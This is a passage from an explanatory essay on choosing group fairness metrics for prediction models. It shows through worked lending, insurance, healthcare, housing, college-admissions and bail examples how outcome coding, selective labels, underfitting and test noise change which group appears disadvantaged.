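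Makhlouf and colleagues similarly suggest equal opportunity if the outcome coded as 1 is desirable, such as being hired, and predictive equality if it is undesirable, such as being fired.

Applied consistently, this rule selects the wrongful denial rate however the bank codes its data. If 1 means "will repay", the outcome is desirable and the rule selects the false negative rate. If 1 means "will default", it selects the false positive rate. Either way, the rate is 0.30 for the orange group and 0.60 for the blue group. But a team might mix the two codings by reasoning that loans help people, choosing the false negative rate, and applying it to a model in which 1 means "will default". It would then get 0.40 for the orange group and 0.20 for the blue group, and wrongly conclude that the orange group was worse off.

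Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. They too ask whether a positive prediction helps or punishes. If it helps, they usually favour recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds, which leads to a comparison of wrongful denials. If it punishes, they usually favour precision, which is another name for the positive predictive value. For a model that flags likely defaulters, their advice and the advice of Makhlouf and colleagues give opposite verdicts:

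| Guide | What to compare for a punitive flag | Orange | Blue | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhlouf and colleagues | False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.60 | Blue |
| Ruf and Detyniecki | Precision | 0.50 | 0.57 | Orange |
| Saleiro and colleagues, first option | False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.60 | Blue |
| Saleiro and colleagues, second option | False discovery rate | 0.50 | 0.43 | Orange |

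All four rows compare the same 12 wrongful denials in each group with either the people who would repay or the people the model flags. The two options from Saleiro and colleagues give different results under their own limits. The blue group's false positive rate fails, at 2.0 times the orange group's, but its false discovery rate passes, at 0.86 times the orange group's.

In Ruf and Detyniecki's own example, an insurer flags suspicious claims, and women are worse off on both false positive rate and precision. The insurer wrongly flags 6 of 28 honest claims from men (21%) and 6 of 14 from women (43%). Of the claims it flags, 7 of 13 from men (54%) and 2 of 8 from women (25%) are fraudulent. A third of all claims are fraudulent in each group, whereas in the loan example the two measures conflict because the groups have different base rates.

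The insurance example also shows that the name "equal opportunity" can be misleading. When fraud is coded as 1, equal opportunity requires the insurer to catch dishonest men and dishonest women at equal rates. Predictive equality is the metric that protects honest customers. Saleiro and colleagues note that equal opportunity's inventors proposed it for cases where the positive outcome is an advantage to the person, and being labelled fraudulent is not.

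Asking whether a prediction is punitive therefore doesn't settle which denominator to use. AI Verify Foundation, which publishes a testing toolkit, addresses this in its own version of the fairness tree by adding a question about whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In its hiring example, a person makes the final decision, and the guide selects the true positive rate, which divides by the number of qualified candidates. But a qualified candidate who is rejected is in the same position whether or not a person approved the decision.

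It helps to ask who would complain about the errors a metric counts. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question* uses a model that predicts which college applicants will graduate. A false positive is a student who was predicted to graduate but drops out, which lowers the university's graduation rate, so precision mostly matters to the university. If the positive label means "will drop out" instead, precision is the share of flagged applicants who would drop out, which matters a great deal to a flagged applicant. Similarly, the precision of default predictions matters to refused loan applicants who don't know whether they would have repaid.

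### When the right rate is not observable

Sometimes the metric that a guide recommends can't be calculated from the available data. An insurer learns whether a claim was fraudulent mainly by investigating it, so it can calculate the precision of its flags. A bank sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels, so it can calculate the share of them who repay but not its wrongful denial rate.

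Makhlouf and colleagues give two different answers about which fairness metric suits lending. They first list lending among the cases where fairness depends on recall, because approving deserving applicants matters more to fairness than ensuring that every borrower is deserving. Later they point out that, in practice, lenders can't observe which denials were wrong, and recommend predictive parity instead.

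Predictive parity can make a bank seem lenient towards the group whose good borrowers it rejects more often, just as looking only at hires did in the earlier example. A bank that can calculate only predictive parity should publish it with a statement that it describes only approved borrowers, and look for other evidence about the people it rejected.

Barr and colleagues consider these rates, like other measures from the confusion table, inappropriate when base rates differ substantially for no apparent causal reason. They recommend measures that use the scores directly. One is balance for the positive class, but differing base rates affect it too. The two-score bank's scores are calibrated, yet the average score of people who would repay is 0.72 in the orange group and 0.56 in the blue group. The other is calibration, but comparing it across groups would not reveal the same bank's unequal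 wrongful denial rates.

The guides also assume that some error rate should be equal across groups, which *Fairness in machine learning* rejects. A team that accepts Long's argument can still use the guides to decide which gap to investigate.

Equal opportunity is the popular choice. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 publications from 2023 and early 2024 that measured the fairness of a model. Eleven used equal opportunity and two used predictive equality. Equal opportunity may have been appropriate in some of the eleven, since it is the right choice when the favourable outcome is 1. But Monnier and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely compare fairness notions, even in the simpler case of two groups.

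### How toolkits treat the code 1

Nothing in a column of zeros and ones shows which value is favourable, so fairness software either relies on the user to know or makes an assumption. Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, the documentation for its SageMaker Clarify service, uses 1 for a positive outcome "such as an application acceptance". It also distinguishes a favoured group from a disfavoured one. Suppose a bank names orange as the favoured group and blue as the disfavoured one, but its data have defaulting as 1:

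| Amazon's metric | Repaying is 1 | Defaulting is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in positive predictions (orange minus blue) | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Disparate impact (blue divided by orange) | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Recall difference (orange minus blue) | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| "Difference in acceptance rates" (orange minus blue) | +0.11 | −0.07 |

By every figure in the last column, the blue group appears to be doing better. Under Amazon's guidance on disparate impact, a value above 1 means the disfavoured group has more of the positive predictions, which here are predictions of default. An auditor who looked only for values below 0.80 would pass the bank, although it approves 60% of orange applicants and 30% of blue ones. The two-sided limits in Aequitas would at least flag the 1.75.

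The name of the last metric in the table can mislead even when the outcomes are coded correctly. The metric compares precision, not the shares of applicants whom the model accepts.

Fairlearn defines equal opportunity as a condition on people whose outcome is 1, and explains it with qualified job applicants. The code examples in its guide supply outcomes, predictions and groups, with no setting for the favourable outcome. They use 18 made-up people in three groups, and the results are easy to recalculate with the codes swapped. The demographic parity difference is 0.25 either way. The demographic parity ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The largest gap in true positive rates, which equal opportunity depends on, rises from 0.2 to 1.0. (One of the groups has only a single person whose outcome is 0, so the larger gap would mean little in a real audit.)

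Aequitas requires a column of scores and, for error rates, a column of outcomes called "label_value", according to its tutorial *Bias and Fairness*. Because the columns are separate, a team could reverse one and forget the other. If the bank codes repaying as 1 in its predictions but defaulting as 1 in its outcomes, the software will count every correct prediction as an error. Accuracy for the 100 loan applicants would fall from 64% to 36%, which should alert the team to a problem. Reversing both columns is harder to notice, because accuracy stays at 64%.

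Oracle's documentation for Guardian AI, another fairness toolkit, comes closest to dealing with the problem. It classifies each metric as suitable for punitive uses, assistive uses or both. Users should compare false positive rates for a punitive model, such as one that flags loan applicants as high risk, and false negative rates for an assistive model, such as one that selects people for job interviews. But they still have to check that the positive class in their data matches the type of use. In Oracle's example, which predicts incomes, the user makes an income above $50,000 the positive class in the line of code that splits the data, so anyone who reads only the line that calculates the metric wouldn't see that choice.

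AI Verify Foundation's table of metrics swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. It describes the false negative rate as the percentage of incorrect predictions among actual negatives, and the false positive rate as the percentage among actual positives. A user who relied on these descriptions would choose the wrong metric even with correctly coded data.

### When being predicted sick brings help

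Repayment is favourable in every sense. Other outcomes are bad for the person but support a decision that the person wants. One example comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an American algorithm that scored patients' health needs. Patients with high scores could get extra help, so a prediction of serious illness was favourable. For the purpose of choosing a metric, illness itself was also the favourable outcome, because it supported giving the patient that help.

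The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Barr and colleagues explain that Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Makhlouf and colleagues add that white patients therefore benefited more from the extra help.

When a model predicts illness to decide who gets help, a team might mistakenly classify the prediction as punitive because illness is a bad outcome, and so compare false positive rates. Those rates would measure how often healthy people got help they didn't need, but the main harm would be to sick people who went without it.

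An audit might also measure the right error against the wrong outcome. Suppose ten white patients and ten Black patients are seriously ill, but only eight of the white patients and five of the Black patients have high costs. A model that predicts high costs perfectly will select those 13 people for help. It makes no wrongful denials when measured against costs, but when measured against illness, it wrongly denies help to 20% of the white patients and 50% of the Black patients.

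Choosing a better outcome doesn't guarantee correct predictions for every group. *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes score that ignores race. It reports that among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15%, the actual rate of diabetes is close to 2%. If a clinic screened everyone with a predicted risk above 1.5%, these patients would miss a test even though their actual risk is above the threshold, so underpredicting their risk would be unfavourable to them.

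### Child-welfare referrals

Child-welfare tools estimate how likely a child is to suffer abuse or neglect. False positives and false negatives can both do severe harm, and the parents and the child may want different decisions, so there may be no single favourable outcome.

Makhlouf and colleagues' discussion of child maltreatment prediction shows how hard it is to decide which error matters more. They list it among the cases where precision matters most, because wrongly predicting maltreatment can put a child in foster care. Elsewhere they reject overall accuracy as a measure for the same kind of tool, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a missed case.

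An agency can avoid choosing between the two error rates by reporting both under plain names, such as "families wrongly referred" and "children missed". It must then openly justify how it weighs one against the other. It would also need to consider where its data come from. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people call the child-abuse hotline about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white families. Further scrutiny makes these families more likely to fall short of some requirement, which seems to confirm the prediction.

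### Interest rates

Someone has to specify which direction is favourable even when the outcome is an interest rate rather than a yes-or-no decision. Borrowers want a low rate, and lenders usually charge more when they think default is more likely, so a lender that underpredicts repayment will usually overcharge the borrower.

The size of the error matters as well. Suppose a lender wants only to break even, has no other costs, and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If the probability of repaying is p and the interest rate is r, the lender breaks even when p(1 + r) = 1, so:

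r = 1/p − 1

A borrower with a 95% chance of repaying should pay 5.3% interest. If the model predicts 90%, the lender will charge 11.1%. If the model predicts 100% for a second borrower who also has a 95% chance of repaying, that borrower will pay no interest. The two prediction errors cancel out, but the two interest rates average 5.6%, slightly above the correct 5.3%. A team that cares about what borrowers pay should therefore calculate signed errors in the interest rate as well as in the predicted probability.

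Groups are easy to compare on a continuous scale, for example by their average signed errors. Barr and colleagues, however, state that only one of the measures they review can handle continuous predictions, the one that checks whether similar people get similar predictions. They exclude the others because those require comparisons between groups. Fairlearn defines demographic parity for continuous predictions as having the same share of each group above every possible value or, in a simpler version, as having similar group averages. When the predictions are interest rates, the group with the higher average pays more, so a tool that treats higher values as better would label the wrong group as favoured.

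### A flag with two uses

Whether a prediction is favourable can depend on how it is used. Suppose a city's model predicts which tenants will miss a rent payment, coding a missed payment as 1. An advice office uses its predictions to offer emergency money, and a housing office uses them to begin evictions. Suppose also that the figures for the tenants match those for the loan applicants, with paying the rent in place of repaying the loan.

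In the housing office, the harmful error is flagging a tenant who would have paid, which happens to 30% of such tenants in the orange group and 60% in the blue group. In the advice office, the harmful error is failing to flag a tenant who would miss a payment, which happens to 40% of such tenants in the orange group and 20% in the blue group. The blue group is therefore worse off in the housing office and the orange group in the advice office, although the predictions are the same in both.

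The city therefore needs a separate audit for each office. If the advice office later passes its list to the housing office, the audit it has already done will be about the wrong error. (Child-welfare predictions can change in the same way, since a high score might lead to early support for a family in one place and to foster care in another.)

### A procedure for choosing the metric

City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells its teams to begin with the groups a system could harm and the kinds of harm it could cause, and only then to select a metric with a fairness tree. That order makes sense, because the codes in a dataset can't answer those questions. A team could proceed as follows:

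1. Name the decision, the people it affects and what they want from it. If the prediction feeds into several decisions, repeat the procedure for each.
2. Write down in words the outcome that supports the decision they want. Don't look at the codes yet.
3. Check what the data record in place of that outcome, and for whom.
4. Describe both errors, say who suffers from each, and decide how much weight each should get.
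5. Choose what to divide by. To measure harm to people with the favourable outcome, divide by the number of those people. To measure how reliable denials are, divide by the number of denials. For scores and prices, use signed errors.
6. Find out what 1 means in the outcomes, the predictions and the software, and translate the chosen measure into the software's terms. Then test it on a few made-up people. If the only error in the test is a wrongful denial in one group, the chosen metric should show that group as worse off.
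7. Publish each group's rates and counts for both errors, along with the gap.

For bail and lending, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Bail | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Release before trial, which the defendant wants | A loan at a fixed rate, which the applicant wants |
| 2. Favourable outcome | Returning to court without a new arrest | Repaying the loan |
| 3. Data | Missed court dates and arrests, only for people whom the court released | Repayments, only for people whom the bank approved |
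| 4. Errors | Jailing someone who would have returned without a new arrest; releasing someone who misses court or harms another person | Refusing someone who would repay; lending to someone who defaults |
| 5. Main measure | Wrongful denials divided by everyone who would have returned without a new arrest | Wrongful denials divided by everyone who would have repaid |
| 6. Name in the software | False positive rate, if missing court or re-arrest is 1 | False negative rate if repaying is 1; false positive rate if defaulting is 1 |
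| 7. Also publish | Mistaken releases in each group, with missed court dates and arrests listed separately | Mistaken grants in each group, and approval and denial rates |

Neither a court nor a bank can calculate these error rates from its own records alone, because of selective labels. Each can count its mistaken grants but not its wrongful denials, so it would have to estimate the missing numbers and explain its method.

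## What makes a model underpredict for one group

A court or bank that suspects a gap in wrongful denials has to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. The model may be too simple to identify one group's good borrowers. The training records may be wrong, or may leave out everyone the bank rejected. Or the inputs may be noisy, so that people with equal prospects get different scores by chance. A more flexible model can help if the old one was too simple, but it will reproduce errors in the records more closely.

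### Models that are too simple

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, build on Kamishima and colleagues' distinction between two sources of bias. "Negative legacy" is bias already in the data, from poor sampling, wrong labels or past discrimination. "Underestimation" is bias the algorithm adds by predicting a rare outcome for a minority group even less often than it occurs in the data. It comes from underfitting, where the model is too simple for its data and picks up only the strongest patterns.

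Their underestimation score is the number of people in a group whom the model predicts to have the outcome, divided by the number who have it. For the loans, where the outcome is repayment, the score is 0.90 for the orange group and 0.60 for the blue group. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) uses 1 minus this score, which gives 0.10 and 0.40, and treats a larger number as a higher probability that the model misses someone who has the outcome.

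But mistaken grants raise the ratio, and the model misses 60% of the good blue borrowers, not 40%. If the bank approved 8 more blue applicants who would default, the blue group's underestimation score would rise to 1.00, a perfect score, even though the same 12 good borrowers would still have no loans.

Cunningham and Delany tested their idea on the Adult dataset, 48,842 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. In these data, 30% of men and 11% of women earn that much. The researchers trained two versions of a model that combines small decision trees, one with 5 trees and one with 50. Both versions predicted too few high earners, especially among women. The 5-tree version was worse, predicting that only 6% of women earn over $50,000, for a score of about 0.55. The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy, which was 85% for the 5-tree version and 86% for the 50-tree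 version.

An even simpler model, with no trees, can do no better than give everyone the overall rate, a 24% chance of a high income. At a threshold of 50%, it predicts no high earners. A more detailed model might divide 100 women into a group of 10, each with an 80% chance of a high income, and a group of 90 that includes only 3 high earners. It would predict 10 high earners where there are 11, for a score of 0.91. Men's overall rate is closer to the threshold, so it takes less evidence to raise a man's predicted chance above it.

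A model's scores can be wrong in the opposite direction from its yes-or-no predictions. The model with no trees gives everyone a score of 0.24, which is 0.13 too high for women on average and 0.06 too low for men. It overpredicts women's chances of a high income, yet it predicts "no" for every woman who has one.

In yes-or-no predictions with a threshold of 50%, an underfitted model tends to predict the more common outcome. When the favourable outcome is rare, like a high income or a job offer, the model does harm by not predicting it often enough. When the favourable outcome is common, the model tends to grant it by mistake.

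Cunningham and Delany's second test illustrates this. They used data from the news organisation ProPublica on 7,214 defendants, in which 39% of white defendants and 48% of the others reoffended. A decision tree with only 30 end points predicted too few reoffenders, especially among white defendants. Their terminology makes this harder to see, because their formulas define the positive class as the desirable outcome, but in this test they coded reoffending as positive because it was rarer.

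They call this underestimation, but the error favoured white defendants. The tree overpredicted the favourable outcome, most of all for white defendants. It was also more accurate on new cases than a tree with over 1,300 end points, so a court choosing between them on accuracy alone would pick the one that favoured white defendants more.

Two further experiments suggest that underfitting widens an existing difference between groups more than it creates one. Cunningham and Delany took two datasets of about 400 records each and attached a made-up minority label to 15% of the people with the desirable outcome and 30% of the rest. Four of seven standard methods, including logistic regression, then predicted even fewer desirable outcomes for the minority than the data contained, but the three based on decision trees didn't. They also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on complexity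 that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns. Strong regularisation reduced predictions of the desirable outcome, but it did so about equally for both groups when the label was equally common among people with and without that outcome.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, found in simulated college admissions that underestimation also grew when they added noise to the inputs or made the minority smaller. To correct it, they added invented records of successful minority applicants, made by copying real records and changing either the applicant's group or the outcome. With a fixed rule for how many to add, one version of the method gave scores from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on the data. Tuning the number of records for each dataset brought the scores close to 1.

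Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*, kept the data unchanged and trained the model for both accuracy on both outcomes and a score near 1. This almost eliminated underestimation on three datasets with little loss of accuracy. But a team that uses either remedy should still count wrongful denials separately.

### Records that are wrong or missing

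If the recorded outcomes are wrong, a model can fit them perfectly and still underpredict. Suppose a bank's records list 10 of the 20 good blue borrowers as defaulters because a debt collector logged their payments late. The recorded base rate for the blue group is then 10/40, or 0.25, when the true rate is 0.50. For any model, the true error has two parts:

prediction − truth = (prediction − record) + (record − truth)

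A model that matches the records exactly has an average error of 0 in the first part and −0.25 in the second. Fairness software computes only the first part, so it would not detect the problem, as in the earlier wage and healthcare examples. To measure the second part, the bank needs evidence from outside its records. For example, it could check a sample of defaults against borrowers' bank statements.

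Sometimes the successes are missing altogether. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) models training data from which some of a group's positive examples have disappeared. Let β be the share of positive examples that remain, b the group's true base rate, and r the base rate in the damaged data. If all the negative examples remain, then:

1/β = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − r) / r]

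If half of the blue repayers are missing from the data, 10 repayers and 20 defaulters are left, so r is 1/3. The formula gives 1 × 2 = 2, so each remaining repayer should count twice. The bank can use this correction only if it knows the true base rate, which it can't get from the damaged data.

### Selective labels

A bank has no repayment records for applicants it rejected. If its past decisions were harsher on one group, a new model that is fair to the applicants the bank accepted can still be unfair to applicants in general.

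Suppose half of the good borrowers in each group have high scores and half have middling ones. In the past, the bank lent to every orange applicant but only to blue applicants with high scores. It now plans to use a model that approves only high scores:

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers with high scores | 20 | 10 |
| Good borrowers with middling scores | 20 | 10 |
| Good borrowers in the bank's records | 40 | 10 |
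| Wrongful denial rate in the records | 20/40 = 50% | 0/10 = 0% |
| True wrongful denial rate | 20/40 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Rate in the records after the adjustment | 0% | 0% |
| True rate after the adjustment | 0% | 10/20 = 50% |

The model treats the groups equally, but in the records it seems to favour the blue group. To correct this apparent bias, the team also approves orange applicants with middling scores. Its records then show no wrongful denials in either group, but the bank turns away half of the good blue borrowers.

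Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, analyse this problem and call its source "disparate benefit of the doubt". In the example, past loan officers gave the benefit of the doubt to orange applicants with middling scores but not to similar blue applicants. Once a team equalises the groups' recorded rates, the gap between their true rates equals the difference in how much the records understate each one. Here the records understate the blue group's rate by 50 points and the orange group's by 0, so the gap is 50 points.

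Kallus and Zhou prove that when past decision-makers treated one group more harshly, that group stays worse off if the records understate its rate more than the other group's across the range of thresholds in use. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the adjusted policy always set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than it would have set with complete data.

They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model on people whom officers had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and imagined police using it to decide whom to search. Having no weapon is the favourable outcome, so a wrongful denial is a search of an innocent person. They adjusted the model until it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the police records. Then they estimated the rates for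 the city's whole population:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, police records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

With both error rates required to be equal, the estimates for the city ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each police precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resemble the other residents. This assumption is doubtful because officers stop people who look suspicious to them, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

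Kallus and Zhou propose giving more weight to records of people whom past decision-makers seldom approved. Suppose the bank had lent to a random fifth of the blue applicants with middling scores, so that its records included 2 of the 10 good borrowers among them. A model that approved only applicants with high scores would reject 2 of the 12 good blue borrowers on record, or 17%. Counting each of those two borrowers five times gives 10 out of 20, the true rate of 50%. But if the bank never lent to such applicants, as in the table, it has no records to reweight.

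The method also assumes that past decisions depended only on information in the data. Suppose loan officers asked blue applicants with middling scores for a reference letter, lent only to those with good letters, and didn't keep the letters. These borrowers would probably repay more often than others with the same scores. A model trained on their loans would then overpredict repayment for blue applicants in general, even though the loan officers had been harsher on them. (Researchers who study bail have another option, which is to compare strict judges with lenient ones.)

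### Cleary's test and the overprediction of grades

Noise in a model's inputs can cause prediction errors that differ between groups even when the outcome records are complete and correct. Most of the evidence on this comes from college admissions, where researchers have looked for such errors since the 1960s.

Cole's *Bias in Selection* examines several tests, including Cleary's from 1968, which checks whether prediction errors for a group tend to be in one direction. A researcher fits a separate line for each group to predict college grades from test scores, then compares the lines. If they coincide, one equation works for everyone. If a group's line lies below the line fitted to all groups together, the common equation overpredicts that group's grades.

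According to Cole, early studies very rarely found that admissions exams underpredicted minority students' grades, though many people had expected that result. More often, the groups' regression lines were similar or the minority group's line was lower.

Later research with far more data supports this. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, analysed first-year grades at 176 American colleges from 2006 to 2008. Among students with the same high-school grades and SAT scores, college grades on a four-point scale averaged 0.19 points lower for Black students than for white students, 0.10 lower for Hispanic students than for white students, and 0.15 higher for women than for men. A single equation for all students therefore tends to overpredict grades for Black and Hispanic students and underpredict them for women.

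Colleges varied widely around these averages. In many samples, the equations overpredicted or underpredicted a group's grades by as much as 0.25 points. Aguinis and colleagues found that differences in sample size and in the students' scores didn't account for all of this variation, so a college can't assume the national pattern applies to its own students.

### How noise separates the lines

Cleary's test can find a gap even if the exam measures everyone equally well. Suppose each person's score is their true ability plus luck, and that luck averages zero in both groups. Suppose also that college performance depends on ability in the same way for everyone. The test's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from ability. A formula that Kelley published in 1927 gives the best prediction of ability from a score:

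predicted ability = ρ × score + (1 − ρ) × group average

If the reliability is 0.8 and the groups average 100 and 90, the predictions are:

| Test score | Group that averages 100 | Group that averages 90 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| 95 | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The scores cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

difference = (1 − ρ) × (difference in group averages) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

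A score of 100 is ordinary in the higher-scoring group but well above average in the lower-scoring group. People whose scores are unusually high for their group have had good luck more often than bad.

If a college builds its equation from the higher-scoring group alone, it will overpredict for the lower-scoring group by 2 points at every score. If it uses both groups and they are the same size, it will predict 95 for someone who scores 95. That is 1 point too high on average for the lower-scoring group and 1 point too low for the other. (Credit files contain noise too, so a similar effect can arise in lending.)

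Noise in the exam may explain only part of the gap in real grades. The three SAT sections had reliabilities of about 0.9, so if two groups' average scores were one standard deviation apart, the formula would put their lines 0.1 standard deviations apart. If one standard deviation of ability were worth half a grade point, that gap would be 0.05 grade points, about a quarter of the 0.19 that Aguinis and colleagues found for Black students. But Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts point out in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that a test is less reliable among people of similar ability. Applicants to the same college tend to be similar in ability, so noise could have a larger effect among them.

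### More wrongful denials despite overprediction

If a common equation overpredicts a group's grades, it seems to favour that group. Yet the same noise can cause the college to reject more of the group's qualified applicants. Borsboom and colleagues show this with an example in which everyone is qualified. Applicants have an ability either 1 or 2 points above the pass mark, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point. A person who is 1 point above the mark fails the test 16% of the time, and a person who is 2 points above it fails 2% of the time:

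| | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point above the mark | 80% | 20% |
| 2 points above the mark | 20% | 80% |
| Wrongful denial rate | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 13% | 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 5% |
| Average ability of those who score 1.5 above | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The last row extends their example. People with an ability of 1 and people with an ability of 2 are equally likely to score 1.5 points above the mark, so this score doesn't help tell them apart, and the average ability of people who get it is just their group's average. If the groups are the same size, a common equation predicts an ability of 1.5 for this score. That is 0.3 too high for the lower-scoring group, yet this group loses 13% of its qualified applicants while the other loses 5%.

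The two results compare different people. Overprediction compares people with the same score, and a given score is more often due to good luck in the lower-scoring group. Wrongful denial compares qualified people, and more of those in the lower-scoring group are barely qualified, so a little bad luck is enough to make them fail.

Assuming that abilities and errors follow a normal distribution, Borsboom and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two groups have different average abilities but the same spread, and the test works identically for both. In simulations with averages one standard deviation apart, wrongful denial rates usually differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted people who were qualified was also lower in the lower-scoring group, by up to 20 points with less reliable tests.

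Their discussion seems to contradict this where it states that the group with higher average ability will have more people "who should have been accepted but were not". That is true as a share of the people rejected, but not as a share of the people qualified. The loan model's two measures of wrongful denials conflict in the same way.

A college can remove the overprediction by using a separate equation for each group, but it will then wrongly reject more of the qualified applicants from the lower-scoring group. Suppose it admits people with a predicted ability of at least 96. Under Kelley's formula, applicants from the higher-scoring group need a score of 95, and those from the lower-scoring group need 97.5.

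Cole objected in the 1970s that using a separate equation to select from each group penalises a group whose performance is hard to predict. She proposed an "equal opportunity model", under which people who could succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. This requires equal wrongful denial rates, a condition that machine-learning researchers gave the same name decades later. To meet it in the example, the college would have to lower the pass mark for the lower-scoring group and so admit more people who are likely to struggle.

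Borsboom and colleagues are reluctant to use different pass marks for different groups. They tend to favour the statistician Howard Wainer's distinction between tests as measurements and tests as contests. A doctor should use whatever group information improves a diagnosis, but two people with the same score in a competition should get the same result. They prefer to reduce the noise, and suggest adding questions that measure ability more precisely near the pass mark, where most wrong decisions occur.

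### The dispute over Cleary's test

Professional standards for educational and employment testing still use Cleary's approach, but Borsboom and colleagues reject it as a definition of bias. If groups differ in average ability, a test that measures everyone in the same way will usually fail Cleary's criterion. Adding questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group can make a test pass, because they lower that group's scores until the overprediction disappears.

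The result can also reverse if a researcher predicts test scores from grades. Suppose grades are as noisy as test scores, with a reliability of 0.8, and the groups' true averages are again 10 points apart. Among students with the same grades, those from the lower-scoring group will have test scores 2 points lower on average. A researcher could take this as evidence that the test is too hard on them, although Cleary's method would show that the test overpredicts their grades in the same data.

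These are good reasons not to treat overprediction as proof that a test favours a group, but the prediction errors can still do harm. If a college admits students to a course because it overpredicts their grades, some of them may drop out with debts, whatever caused the errors.

The prediction errors may also come from the grades. Aguinis and colleagues list possible explanations, including differences in course difficulty, lenient grading of one group, differences in mentoring, and stereotype threat, the idea that fear of confirming a stereotype harms performance. If lecturers mark Black students' work too harshly, the equation "overpredicts" only because the recorded grades are too low. Colleges also have no grades for applicants they rejected, so selective labels can distort the comparison.

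### Schools, race and predicted grades

Evidence suggests that some of the overprediction has more to do with schools than with race. In *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) studied students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and went to the City University of New York. Once they accounted for school characteristics, they found no overprediction by race among students from the same school. The equations overpredicted more for students from schools with larger shares of Black and Hispanic students.

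This result may mean that such schools prepare students less well for college than their scores suggest. It also fits Kelley's formula, with the school as the relevant group, because a high score at a low-scoring school is more likely to be a lucky one. Under either explanation, an equation that adjusted for race would correct for the wrong variable, at least for these students. The study covers one city and one university system, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

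Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a report from the company that makes the ACT admissions test, shows how easily the direction of an error is overlooked. Sanchez used data on 4,711 students at ten public universities in one southern state to predict who would average a C or better in their first year. The true positive rates were similar for all racial groups, so there was no large gap in wrongful denials. But two models that used high-school grades made fewer mistaken predictions of success for African American students than for white students. Sanchez classes this as a "substantial disadvantage", although such errors favour the student.

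The gap fell within the report's limits when Sanchez removed race from the logistic regression that used both grades and ACT scores. With race included, African American students' estimated odds of a C or better were about 27% lower than those of white students with the same grades, scores and background, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Without race, the model gives similar students the same prediction regardless of race, which raises the predictions for African American students and probably leads to more mistaken predictions of success. The metric may therefore have improved because the model overpredicted more.

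The models also predicted the common outcome too often. The version with race predicted success for 96.7% of the students who got a C or better, and 84.8% of its predictions of success were correct. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an underestimation score of 1.14, which means it predicted 14% more successes than occurred. Together with its accuracy of 82.9%, these figures imply that it also predicted success for more than 80% of the students who got below a C. A university that used it to decide who needed extra tutoring would miss most of those students.

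## Bail: people wrongly predicted to reoffend or miss court

Researchers who study bail usually code misconduct as 1, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Wrongful denials of bail are therefore false positives, and mistaken grants are false negatives. The harm from either error depends on how the court turns scores into recommendations.

### From a score to a recommendation

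Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a points system from the funder Arnold Ventures. Its developers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The assessment separately predicts whether a defendant will miss court, be arrested for any new offense, or be arrested for a new violent offense.

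*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) describes how Multnomah County, Oregon, scores defendants on their risk of missing court and of a new arrest. A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year would score 4 out of 7 for missing court: 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. That score puts the defendant in group 4 of 6. The same defendant would score 7 out of 13 for a new arrest: 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. That score falls in group 5 of 6.

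Multnomah County staff use a grid to turn the two group numbers into a level of monitoring. The lowest level is release with no reporting, and the highest is a weekly phone call and possibly a monthly visit. The county's judges don't use the scores to decide whom to jail, so the direct harm from a score that is too high is needless monitoring.

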